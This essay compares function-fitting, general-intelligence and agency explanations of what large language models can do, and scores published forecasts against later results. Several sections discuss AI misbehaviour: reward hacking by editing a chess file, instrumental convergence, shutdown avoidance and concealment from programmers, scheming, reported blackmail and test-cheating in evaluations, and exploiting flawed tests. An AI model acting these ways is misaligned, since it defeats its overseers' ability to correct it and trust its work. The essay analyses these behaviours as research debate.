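# Function fitting, general intelligence and agency as explanations of what large language models can do

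## Three explanations of what language models do

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Companies build these models by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the program's predictions match a huge collection of writing. The models write software and solve competition mathematics problems, but nobody designed the internal steps they use, so people disagree about what kind of thing the training has made.

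Explanations of what large language models can do fall into three competing groups. The first treats the models as very large function fitters, which approximate the relation between inputs and outputs in their training examples. The second centers on general intelligence, a single problem-solving ability that carries over from one field to another, though its supporters disagree about whether the models have it. The third holds that capable systems become agents, so the best way to predict their behavior is to ask what they are trying to achieve. Supporters of each view have made forecasts with dates about whether models would solve new problems, break out of test environments or resist shutdown.

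### From text prediction to agents with tools

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector, which is a list of coordinates. Each layer then mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

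The first training stage, pretraining, consists of predicting the next token over and over. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, training lowers the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which researchers call the loss. It is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

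For example, the web contains many chess games written as lists of moves, and after the opening 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 the usual next move is Nc6. A model that puts a high probability on Nc6 gets a lower loss. The loss is the same whether the model does this because it has stored that sequence or because its parameters encode something about knights and pawns.

After pretraining, developers train the same parameters further. They fit the model to examples of requests and good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a rater or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a detachable filter on a neutral core. The model also no longer merely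 imitates. If developers reward wins at chess, a move that leads to wins can become more likely even if no human ever wrote it down.

Many recent models also write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text works as scratch paper. In chess, a model can list candidate moves, note that one loses a rook and settle on another. Without the scratch paper, it has to get from the position to a move in a single pass through its layers.

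The model described so far only produces text. It becomes an agent, in the engineer's sense, when the software around it treats some of its outputs as commands to run a program, open a file or query a database. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. Lin illustrates how much this loop matters with GeneGPT, a system that lets a language model query public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics tasks where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Each call in the loop is still next-token prediction. Calling the system an agent in this sense leaves open whether the loop as a whole pursues goals.

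### Fitting, narrow and broad

*LLMs as Function Approximators* (Schlangen, 2024) gives the most cautious version of the fitting view. It divides a prompt into a task description, any worked examples, and a target instance $x$. If the description and examples stay fixed while $x$ varies, the model becomes a function such as "write a limerick about $x$" or "give the best move in position $x$". Schlangen writes $f^*$ for the function the user meant and $\hat{f}$ for the one the prompt evokes. The basic test of a model is how close $\hat{f}$ comes to $f^*$.

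Schlangen calls this a "least commitment" metaphor. It leaves open whether $\hat{f}$ interpolates between training examples or extrapolates beyond them, and whether a prompt retrieves a stored function or induces a new one. Most of the disagreement about language models is about these two questions.

In *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View of MAMLMs*, the economist Brad DeLong argues that MAMLMs ("modern advanced machine learning models") interpolate. Nearly every moderately long string of words is unique, he reasons, so the training data cover the space of possible prompts very thinly. A model must therefore find strings close to the prompt and average their continuations. More resources allow a finer interpolation, but DeLong thought it highly likely that this would run into limits. He sees prompting and reinforcement learning as only steering the input towards regions where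 the training text was good.

The averaging part is too simple. As Lin points out, a pretrained model learns a distribution over continuations, including rare ones, and a search program with a reliable checker can pick out improbable continuations that are correct. The word "close" is a bigger problem. A rule that lets the king move one square and a rule that lets it move two differ by a single word but call for different play. The trained network's output depends on which inputs it treats as close, and we can't work that out from the idea of interpolation alone.

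Another economist, Tom Cunningham (2026), made the idea testable in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* by proposing that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. This is the narrow fitting account, and it assumes that models have far more training data than any human and generalise worse. Tasks vary in difficulty and rarity, and the theory implies that rarity should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. Cunningham gives the example of chess and "chmess", a version of chess with tweaked rules. A typical person might be somewhat better at chess than at chmess, but a typical model should be far better at chess because so much of its skill comes from imitation.

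The theory also offers an explanation for why a model that beats another on one benchmark tends to beat it on others. The big laboratories gather roughly the same data, so the same tasks are common in what their models are trained on. But Cunningham allows that a model will manage a rare task, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and then naming the capital of Bolivia, if it can break the task into common ones. It is unclear which rare tasks this exception leaves out. Choosing a move in chmess also breaks down into common steps, such as reading the new rule, listing the moves it permits, working out each resulting position and comparing them. If a model can work through these steps in writing, the narrow account no longer implies that it will play chmess badly.

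The broad fitting account goes further and holds that scaled-up fitting can learn procedures such as search and planning as well as answers. Nobody thinks that a model literally contains a table, but fitting gained its reputation partly by replacing tables. An older method for learning games used a table with a row for every state of the game and a column for every action, and each entry estimated the future score. The table was useless for states that the program had never visited. In 2013, researchers at DeepMind replaced it with a neural network fitted to the same estimates, which let the program apply its experience to new screens of Atari games.

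Keller and Eisenmann defend the broad account's central step, that a simple training objective need not produce simple processing. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Similarly, if looking several moves ahead lowers the loss on chess games, gradient descent may find parameters that implement this lookahead.

The broad account is probably true, but it is compatible with such different results that none of them is evidence for it. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function. On this account, a model that plays chmess well has fitted a procedure for applying rules, and one that plays badly has fitted habits tied to ordinary chess. A model that deceives its operators has fitted the function that a deceiver computes.

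The broad claim that language models fit functions doesn't predict what they will do on new inputs, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many functions that differ on other inputs. To make predictions, its proponents need to add a claim about which of those functions training tends to find. It might be the simplest, by some stated definition, or the one that takes the network the least computation. Researchers have not agreed on a measure of simplicity that would identify this function for large models. Proponents can still give the account some content by forecasting a result before it is known, but calling a result function fitting afterwards doesn't rule out any other result.

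### General intelligence, exact and approximate

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in it. They pointed to its apparent ability to connect any topics and to do tasks outside the usual scope of narrow systems. This is the general-intelligence account in its plain form, which holds that general intelligence exists and that models have begun to show it. Schlangen criticized the method as a somewhat unsystematic search for tricks the model could do.

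Other people think that general intelligence exists but language models lack it. The blogger Zvi (2025) argued in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* that AGI within years remained a real possibility. Thane Ruthenis replied in a comment that progress was indisputable but was not progress towards AGI. Ruthenis imagines a vast flowchart that maps sequences of observations to the actions a general intelligence would take. An infinite flowchart would behave exactly like a general intelligence without being one internally. Any finite version would only approximate that behaviour, and the approximation would quickly get worse as the available computing power shrank.

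When pressed on why internals should matter if the behaviour is the same, Ruthenis compared the difference to that between a function and its Taylor polynomial, a sum of powers that approximates the function near a chosen point. For example, the polynomial $x - x^3/6 + x^5/120$ approximates the sine function near zero. At $x = 1$ it gives 0.8417, while the sine is 0.8415, so someone who checked only small values of $x$ would conclude that the two were the same. But at $x = 5$ the polynomial gives about 10.2, and a sine never exceeds 1.

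Ruthenis derives several observable differences from this. An approximation may need far more computing power for the same result. It may be very good at some problems and very bad at similar ones, depending on its training data. It may be unable to move into a new field unless a real general intelligence guides it. Theories about ideal agents may predict its behaviour only in some settings. These predictions are better than the usual complaint that a model "doesn't really understand", because each could be shown to be false.

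Ruthenis also compares today's industry to Cyc, a project that tried to reach intelligence by having experts enter facts and rules of thumb. Cyc accumulated 30 million assertions after spending $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Ruthenis spells out the parallel by quoting a passage that also appears in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). According to that passage, laboratories now pay doctors and PhDs to write out examples of their reasoning, and the need for so much made-to-order data implies that models still lack the core of learning that an AGI must have. In the same comment thread, Vladimir Nesov took a milder view, that the results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad made it impossible to rule out AGI from models of roughly current scale. Nesov thought these models clearly lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training.

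The disagreement depends partly on whether the exact thing exists. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth among those who expect a sharp jump in capability once a system reaches AGI, and such a jump makes most sense if there is something definite to reach. One participant in the exchange with Ruthenis doubted that there is. On that view, there are many thinking procedures, which vary along many dimensions, and "generality" is a loose name for some of them taken together. If so, the Taylor comparison fails because there is no single function for the polynomial to approximate.

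### Agency

The agency account is about what a system does with its abilities. On this account, a system is an agent to the extent that the easiest way to predict its behavior is to assume it has a goal and takes whichever action achieves it. The sign of agency is that when one way to reach the goal is blocked, the system switches to another that it has never used before.

Suppose an operator tells a model with tools to beat a strong chess engine, and the model can edit the file that stores the current position. A system that has only learned to play chess would play on and lose, while one that pursues a recorded win would edit the file. A single episode like this is weak evidence of agency, because reinforcement learning that rewarded recorded wins would make file-editing more likely without giving the model any aim beyond that task, which is a case of reward hacking. Evidence for agency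 requires testing whether the model pursues the same aim when the setting changes.

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known defenders of this account. Its most disputed consequence is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Theorists have proved versions of this claim under particular assumptions.

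Agency could arise in two ways, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. Engineers can deliberately build an agent out of fitted parts. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used one network to predict likely moves from a board position, another to predict the likely winner, and a search program that combined their predictions. A system built on the same plan to raise a bank balance would commit fraud wherever fraud raised the balance. The fault would be in the target its builders chose, not in the fitting. Alternatively, training on some ordinary task might produce an unintended goal-seeking process inside the network, with a goal that nobody knows. A language model in a tool loop mixes the two, since engineers build the loop deliberately but specify its goal only through a prompt and a history of training scores.

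Lin holds that current models have no unified beliefs or intentions, and would reserve such words for carefully specified functional roles. The predictive version of the agency account is compatible with this restriction, since it includes no claim about inner experience.

### Where the explanations conflict

Much of the argument between these camps confuses different levels of description. David Marr, a neuroscientist, held that a full account of an information-processing system has to cover three levels: what problem the system solves, what procedure it uses, and how that procedure is physically carried out. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly uses these levels to explain what is wrong with calling language models pattern matchers. The phrase describes the pressure that training applies but not the procedure that results. Kelly compares it to calling a river gravity acting on water, which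 is true but does not explain why the river carved the landscape it did.

"Fitting" describes how the parameters got their values, while "intelligence" and "agency" describe properties that the finished system has or lacks. All three can apply to the same system. A chess program could be produced by fitting, apply a rule it first encountered a minute ago, and be easiest to predict by assuming that it is trying to win. Saying that a model is "only fitting" therefore doesn't refute the claim that it plans. According to Kelly, fitting does explain why models tend to produce probable continuations and do worse on rare or counterfactual tasks.

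The opposite mistake is to infer a model's procedure from its behaviour. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate over what linguists can learn from language models, reports several commentators' warning that a model may match human behaviour without using anything like the human procedure.

The explanations therefore conflict only where their holders expect different behaviour. One example is chmess, a version of chess in which the king can move two squares. If the prompt states the new rule, holders of the narrow fitting account expect a steep drop in the quality of play. People who think that models have general intelligence expect a small drop, about what a competent human would suffer. Ruthenis's position implies an uneven result that improves with computing power. All of these results are compatible with the broad fitting account. The agency account does not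 help predict how good the moves are, and becomes relevant only when the system can do something other than play.

Two chess studies come close to this test. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compared 500 positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games with 500 in which the kings and up to ten other pieces per side stood on random squares. At its lowest reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions and 51.6% of the random ones. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2% and 72.0%, although the study counted badly written moves as illegal and Claude wrote many of those. The rules were the same in both sets of positions, so the rise is what the narrow account would predict.

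Reasoning before answering helps, as the exception for decomposition would lead us to expect. When Pleiss and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning from minimal to moderate, the average advantage it lost per move in the random positions, as measured by a strong chess engine, fell by about 65%. That was still about 25 times the average in familiar positions. This ratio is weaker evidence than the illegal moves, because random positions may simply be harder and the study had no human players for comparison.

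*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports a different result for a much smaller network. The 270-million-parameter model, trained to play chess, consistently chose legal moves in situations very unlike its training data. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, it adapted its strategy to a basic degree but played worse than programs that search explicitly. The two studies used different positions and presented them differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, fitting produced both kinds of model, so knowing that a model was fitted would not have let anyone predict that this one would keep to the rules in unfamiliar positions and that the others, without much room to reason, would not.

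## Predictions made before the results

Forecasts are a better test of the three explanations than reasons found after the results. But a forecast tests an explanation only if it follows from that explanation, and some of the best-known forecasts were just supporters' personal opinions.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students write proofs for six problems. In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for disagreements that the next few years would settle. One of the few they found was over whether an AI would soon win gold at the IMO. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of an AI winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the chance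 of an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these contests at 4%, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

The standard way to work out how much this should change anyone's mind is the likelihood ratio. Take two hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and an observed outcome $E$. Then

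$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the outcome. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For the gold medal, this is 16% divided by 8%, or 2 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now give Yudkowsky's view about 67% and Christiano's 33%. Someone who began at 10 to 1 in Christiano's favor should still favor Christiano by 5 to 1.

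Christiano described this in advance as "1 bit of epistemic credit", where one bit is a doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84% in Christiano's favor, which is about 1.1 to 1, or an eighth of a bit. A forecaster who gives an event a low probability gains little if it doesn't happen, and less than they would lose if it did.

Even a 2 to 1 update may be too large. One commenter thought observers should update by only about 5%, because neither forecaster had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, since the bet compared a few hours of each person's thinking, not their whole models of AI.

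The two probabilities also did not come from rival explanations of language models. Christiano wrote that the bet had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, and that both bettors were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. The bet had more bearing on when powerful AI might arrive. Christiano expected that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. When the bet resolved, one reader admitted to having lost track of the underlying disagreement.

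The terms also allowed either a general system or a collection of special-purpose programs to win. A commenter who had served on the jury of another elite mathematics contest pointed out that a program built only for geometry could collect 14 of the 42 points in a year with two geometry problems. With a favorable set of problems, such as the one in 2015, a collection of special-purpose solvers might reach 35 points, which would have won the bet for Yudkowsky.

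The 2025 result went beyond what the terms required. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who reported that the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei added that the company had not used a narrow, task-specific method. This is evidence against the view that only a specialized system could perform this well.

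The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) result still doesn't separate the explanations very well. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50, a level Chen had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. Google's specialized AlphaProof system had already solved a problem rated 40 the year before. Most of the five could be solved by what Epoch calls doing the obvious thing, so a supporter of the narrow fitting account can say that the training data held enough similar problems. The unsolved problem was the sixth, in combinatorics, and was also the hardest under Christiano's rule. It required creativity and abstraction, and neither company's model found even the right final answer.

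### Forecasts that models would fail

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the most mathematical of the pessimistic forecasts. It starts from the fact that language models are autoregressive, the term for feeding each token they write back in as input. In the slides for a Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposed that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

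$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n,$$

which shrinks exponentially with length. LeCun called such models "doomed" and the problem not fixable without a major redesign. The slides list reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among the things they are not good for.

The algebra is right. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that an error rate of 1% per token halves the chance of a correct answer about every 70 tokens, and a rate of 0.1% halves it about every 700. If an Olympiad proof takes 2,000 tokens, the formula with a 0.1% error rate gives a 13.5% chance of getting one proof right and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting five right in a row. The models that won gold had a single submission and left no logical gaps in five proofs. If the formula described them, their error rate per token must have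 been far below 0.1%.

More likely the formula doesn't describe them. It assumes that $e$ is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one. Miranda suggests comparing it with a two-state model, in which a system that goes off track has some chance of getting back on. Suppose a system goes off track at 1% of steps when it is on track, and gets back on at 5% of steps when it is off. The share of steps it spends on track settles at $0.05/(0.05+0.01)$, or about 83%, however long the text gets. A model that writes a chain of thought can detect a mistake and start again, and mistakes in the scratch work do no harm if the final proof is sound.

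LeCun's forecast follows from autoregression combined with errors that never get repaired. It doesn't follow from the fitting account, although people often cite it in support of that account. A fitted model can learn to repair errors if its training rewards repair, and the architecture LeCun prefers also learns by reducing its prediction error. The Olympiad result did not change LeCun's mind, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the same argument from a talk on September 10, 2025. His specific claim about mathematics was wrong, but his general claim doesn't include a length at which models must fail, so a believer can always move the predicted failure to longer answers.

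Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, made a forecast that does follow from the narrow fitting account. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that language models do "universal approximate retrieval", reconstructing likely completions word by word, whereas a database looks up an exact record. GPT-4 did better than its predecessor on planning problems, either because it could plan or because it had more text to retrieve from. To tell which, Kambhampati's group made retrieval harder without changing the planning, for example by renaming the objects and actions in a block-stacking puzzle. This is a good test because the model's score should collapse if it retrieves but hardly change if it plans.

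The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar claim about novelty. In February 2024, in a remark that Willison recorded, he said that language models work by memorization and interpolation, which is enough "as long as you don't need to adapt to novelty." On the Dwarkesh Podcast later that year, he said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model meets a task that is truly new relative to its training data and adapts on the fly. The narrow account also implies that models will not adapt in this way.

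But Chollet's forecast is harder to score because it allowed an exception. *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* quotes Chollet as writing that models can't adapt to novelty, "at least until" people use them with active inference (updating the model on the task it is given) or inside a search loop. Many of the strongest results since came from systems that try many approaches and check them. These results count against the claim that no system built on a language model can adapt to novelty, but not against the narrower claim that a model alone can't do so in a single attempt. Outsiders also can't easily establish that a task is new when companies keep their training data secret.

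Many researchers shared the general pessimism. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites a survey of 475 experts that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. In it, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The survey doesn't help in choosing between explanations, because the respondents may have had different reasons for their answers, and the question named no date or task.

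### Ruthenis's test

In December 2023, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis predicted that developers could scale language models up a thousandfold without the models developing agency or ending the world. Ruthenis also predicted that such models would not invent whole new fields of science on their own. The two predictions are linked because, in this view, the same hidden planning would make a system dangerous and let it make great discoveries, so a developer who removes the limit on ability also removes the one on risk.

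This prediction follows from Ruthenis's view that general intelligence and agency come together, not from the general-intelligence account alone, which allows for a brilliant system that pursues nothing. Because Ruthenis's view links the two, a system that had the ability without being dangerous would refute the prediction, which is an unusually clear test.

Around the same time, another commenter pressed Ruthenis for a concrete test, and Ruthenis gave one. Someone gives an AI an ordinary goal, such as writing a piece of analytical software. Partway through, the AI runs into a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. It recognizes the gap instead of inventing an answer, works out new theory, solves the sub-problems that come up, and produces software about as good as a human programmer's. The AI must be able to do this often and in most fields, about as easily as GPT-4 could write a graduate-level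 essay. If a system similar to current language models could do all this and stayed as safe as they are, Ruthenis would take it as significant evidence against the whole model.

The other commenter complained that very few living people could pass such a test. Ruthenis agreed that the test was hard and regretted not having an easier one to offer. This is a weakness, because a test that only a finished AGI could pass can't be used to measure progress before then.

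In March 2025, Ruthenis added more detail in *A Bear Case*, predicting that reinforcement learning would not meaningfully generalize beyond domains where answers are easy to check, and that language models would become reliable tools for some fixed tasks but fail outside them. The one explicit exception concerned mathematics. Ruthenis expected that longer chains of thought would not lead to mathematics being solved, but wrote that if it was, "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions."

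Since then, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which makes the exception relevant and brings the ability half of the 2023 test much closer to being met. These results don't refute the forecast about generalization, because mathematics is relatively easy to check. They refute Ruthenis's central claim only if the models also stay safe, which is the other half of the test. If models that do original mathematics also turn out to scheme against their operators, Ruthenis will have been right that ability and danger are linked, despite being wrong about language models.

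### Long tasks and the wish to stay on

Ruthenis got the link between ability and danger from the agency theorists. Nate Soares had argued for it a month earlier in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (So8res, 2023), where he wrote that a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start talking as if it did.

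Soares then predicted that AIs would not succeed at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, without showing more of this kind of wanting. He said that such a success would be a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise," because the world keeps interfering with long plans, and a system that finishes them must keep steering back to its target. He added that the target need not be the one the developers trained for, and that a system good enough at removing obstacles would also treat people who try to shut it down as obstacles.

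The first part is close to a definition, as Soares admits. If wanting means getting past obstacles to an outcome, then any system that gets past the obstacles in a long task wants something. Everyone who accepts the definition gives this a probability near 100%, so observing it doesn't support one view over another. The claim that could turn out false is that such a system will also treat the people who control it as obstacles. One commenter replied that a chess program steers hard towards checkmate but goes on choosing the best chess move even if that move will get it switched off.

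A later reviewer of the post listed ways the step could fail even for a capable agent. An AI could want both to finish a task and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first when the two conflict. Or training could produce a desire that never makes betrayal look attractive in new situations. Soares's post doesn't address either possibility. So the agency account implies that capable systems will get around obstacles, but the forecast that they will resist their operators depends on an extra premise about the scope of their goals.

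Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an undated page on a site to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, describes a threshold for agents that choose actions for their consequences. An agent crosses it when it understands that it is an AI running on a computer, that its programmers have beliefs and goals of their own, and that the wider world matters to its aims. From then on, the page predicts, the agent will by default think "I don't want to be shut down, how can I prevent that?" and consider how to keep the programmers from learning things that would make them shut it down.

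Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope forecast the opposite. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacked the reasoning behind predictions of scheming, by which they mean that an AI secretly plans to escape or gain power while pretending to share its developers' aims. One argument for scheming, based on counting goals, is that many goals would lead an AI to behave well in training so that it can pursue them later, and only a few goals are the intended ones, so training will probably produce one of the many.

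Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999. Of all the functions that give the right sums for 992 training examples, almost all give wrong answers for other pairs. Yet networks trained on those 992 examples generalize to new sums. How a network generalizes depends on which functions training favors, as in the broad fitting account. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

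The objection to bare counting is right, but it doesn't justify the low probability given to scheming, because it removes a reason to expect scheming without giving a reason to rule it out. Several commenters argued that giving simpler goals more weight could repair the counting argument. This version correctly predicts that networks learn addition, and its defenders think that most simple goals would still be the wrong ones. A critic asked what the counting still contributed, and cited an experiment on a game-playing agent. The agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the far right, and it learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this, although many stranger goals would also have fitted the new data.

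Belrose and Pope's forecast is the boldest. If someone else had given spontaneous scheming a 10% chance, a clear case of it would favor that person's forecast over theirs by 100 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for the Olympiad result. But it would be hard to agree on a clear case, because Belrose and Pope expect a trained model to pursue goals like those illustrated in its training data, and the internet is full of stories about scheming machines. A model that imitated those stories would not be scheming spontaneously in their sense.

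### Did the agency theorists predict anything about today's models?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, November 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. Barnett and colleagues also complain that, when language models turned out to be friendly and useful, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theory had always allowed for them. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present-day models as support in an appendix to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, including a Claude model that blackmailed someone in a test and another that regularly cheated at coding. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognizably human failings, which a model could have picked up from human text.

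The charge that the theory predicts nothing about current models is partly unfair. Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory would most naturally predict AIs that plot to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. If they are right about what the theory predicts, it does make a prediction about current models. The Arbital threshold is a prediction too, because an AI doesn't need superhuman ability to understand its own situation. In a 2025 comment, a critic argued that Claude Sonnet 4.5 met every condition on Arbital's list, and asked whether anyone expected it to hack into Anthropic, its developer, to prevent its own retirement.

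Ruthenis replied that the absence of such an attack proves little. A model that wanted to survive and understood its position would see that the attack would fail, and would try something else, such as winning a devoted following among users. In another thread, a defender of Yudkowsky similarly argued that the theory had never predicted takeover attempts by AIs too weak to succeed. The critic there reasonably answered that current models make many mistakes, so they should sometimes overestimate their chances and try anyway. The critic added that researchers should at least find models considering the idea and rejecting it as unrealistic.

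The defender said that parts of the theory would be falsified if a superintelligence could obviously take over and didn't, without a great deal of work to make it safe. The critic objected that evidence from weaker systems can't count only in the theory's favor, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose the chance of seeing blackmail in a test is 60% if the agency account is true and 30% otherwise. Seeing blackmail then doubles the odds that the account is true, while not seeing it multiplies those odds by 40/70, or about 0.57. Anyone who counts blackmail as support for the account must therefore count runs of the same test without blackmail as evidence against it.

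The agency theorists made predictions about models below superintelligence, but they did not say how often the predicted behavior should appear or how to recognize an agent that had crossed the threshold. Models have since broken into outside systems during tests, and both sides can claim to have expected it.

### Which outcomes could tell the explanations apart

An outcome that is equally likely under every explanation is not evidence for any of them, even if it is dramatic. Suppose developers reward a model for passing automatic tests, and it learns to exploit a flaw in them. A function fitter would do this because it learns whatever earned reward, a general problem solver because it can find the loophole, and an agent because the exploit is the easiest route to its goal. If someone gives the three explanations probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the exploit is 90% likely under each,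 multiplying each probability by 90% gives 45%, 27% and 18%. Dividing these by their sum gives the original probabilities.

The table below records what each explanation implied before the results and names the supporters who held individual views. The general-intelligence explanation has two columns, one for each version. The Olympiad row is empty because no explanation implied a date for a gold medal.

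| Outcome | Narrow fitting | Broad fitting | General intelligence, which models have | General intelligence, which models lack (Ruthenis) | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Scores collapse when a planning puzzle gets new names | Expected | No prediction | Not expected | Expected for some puzzles | No prediction |
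| Language models routinely do original mathematics in most fields | Not expected | No prediction | Expected | Not expected | No prediction |
| Models do such work and stay as safe as earlier ones | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Not expected | Not expected (Soares) |
| Models that understand their situation look for ways to avoid shutdown | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Not expected of language models | Expected (Arbital) |
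| Scheming emerges without examples to imitate | Not expected | No prediction (Belrose and Pope: 0.1% or less) | No prediction | Not expected of language models | Expected, at no stated level of ability |
| Models rewarded for passing flawed tests exploit the flaws | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |

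## Learning theory and what fitting can produce

The broad fitting account yields almost no predictions because it doesn't specify which functions training finds. Learning theory, the mathematical study of when a fitted function works on new inputs, only partly fills that gap. Theorists have proved a good deal about what networks can represent and compute, but much less about what training a large language model will produce.

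### What universal approximation leaves out

People who call language models function approximators often cite the universal approximation theorem. Its best-known version concerns a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units, which computes

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed function such as $\max(0, z)$, and training sets the numbers $a_i$, $w_i$ and $b_i$. If $\sigma$ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for every continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some $N$ and parameters put $g(x)$ within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$ everywhere on that set. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) cites a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models.

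The theorem guarantees that a good network exists, but not that training will find it, that $N$ will be small enough to build, or that $g$ will stay close to $f$ outside the chosen set. Hutter, in *Universality of Neural Networks*, calls the ability to approximate a function a necessary precondition for learning it, but it isn't sufficient. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on an interval, so this property can't explain why networks succeed where polynomials fail.

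Suppose a learner is given the points (0,0), (1,1) and (2,4). The function $x^2$ fits them exactly. So does $x^2 + x(x-1)(x-2)$, because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At $x = 3$ the first function gives 9 and the second gives 15. If we multiply the added term by a constant $c$, the value at 3 becomes $9 + 6c$, which can be any number. All these functions have zero training error, so the choice between them depends on the learner's inductive bias, its preference among functions that fit equally well. A learner that prefers polynomials of the lowest degree will predict 9.

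More data rules out some of the rival functions, but only those that disagree with the data. The function $x^2 + \sin(\pi x)$ equals $x^2$ at every whole number, so a million whole-number examples of $x^2$ would not distinguish the two, and neither would a test on new whole numbers. At $x = 2.5$, however, the first function gives 7.25 and the second gives 6.25.

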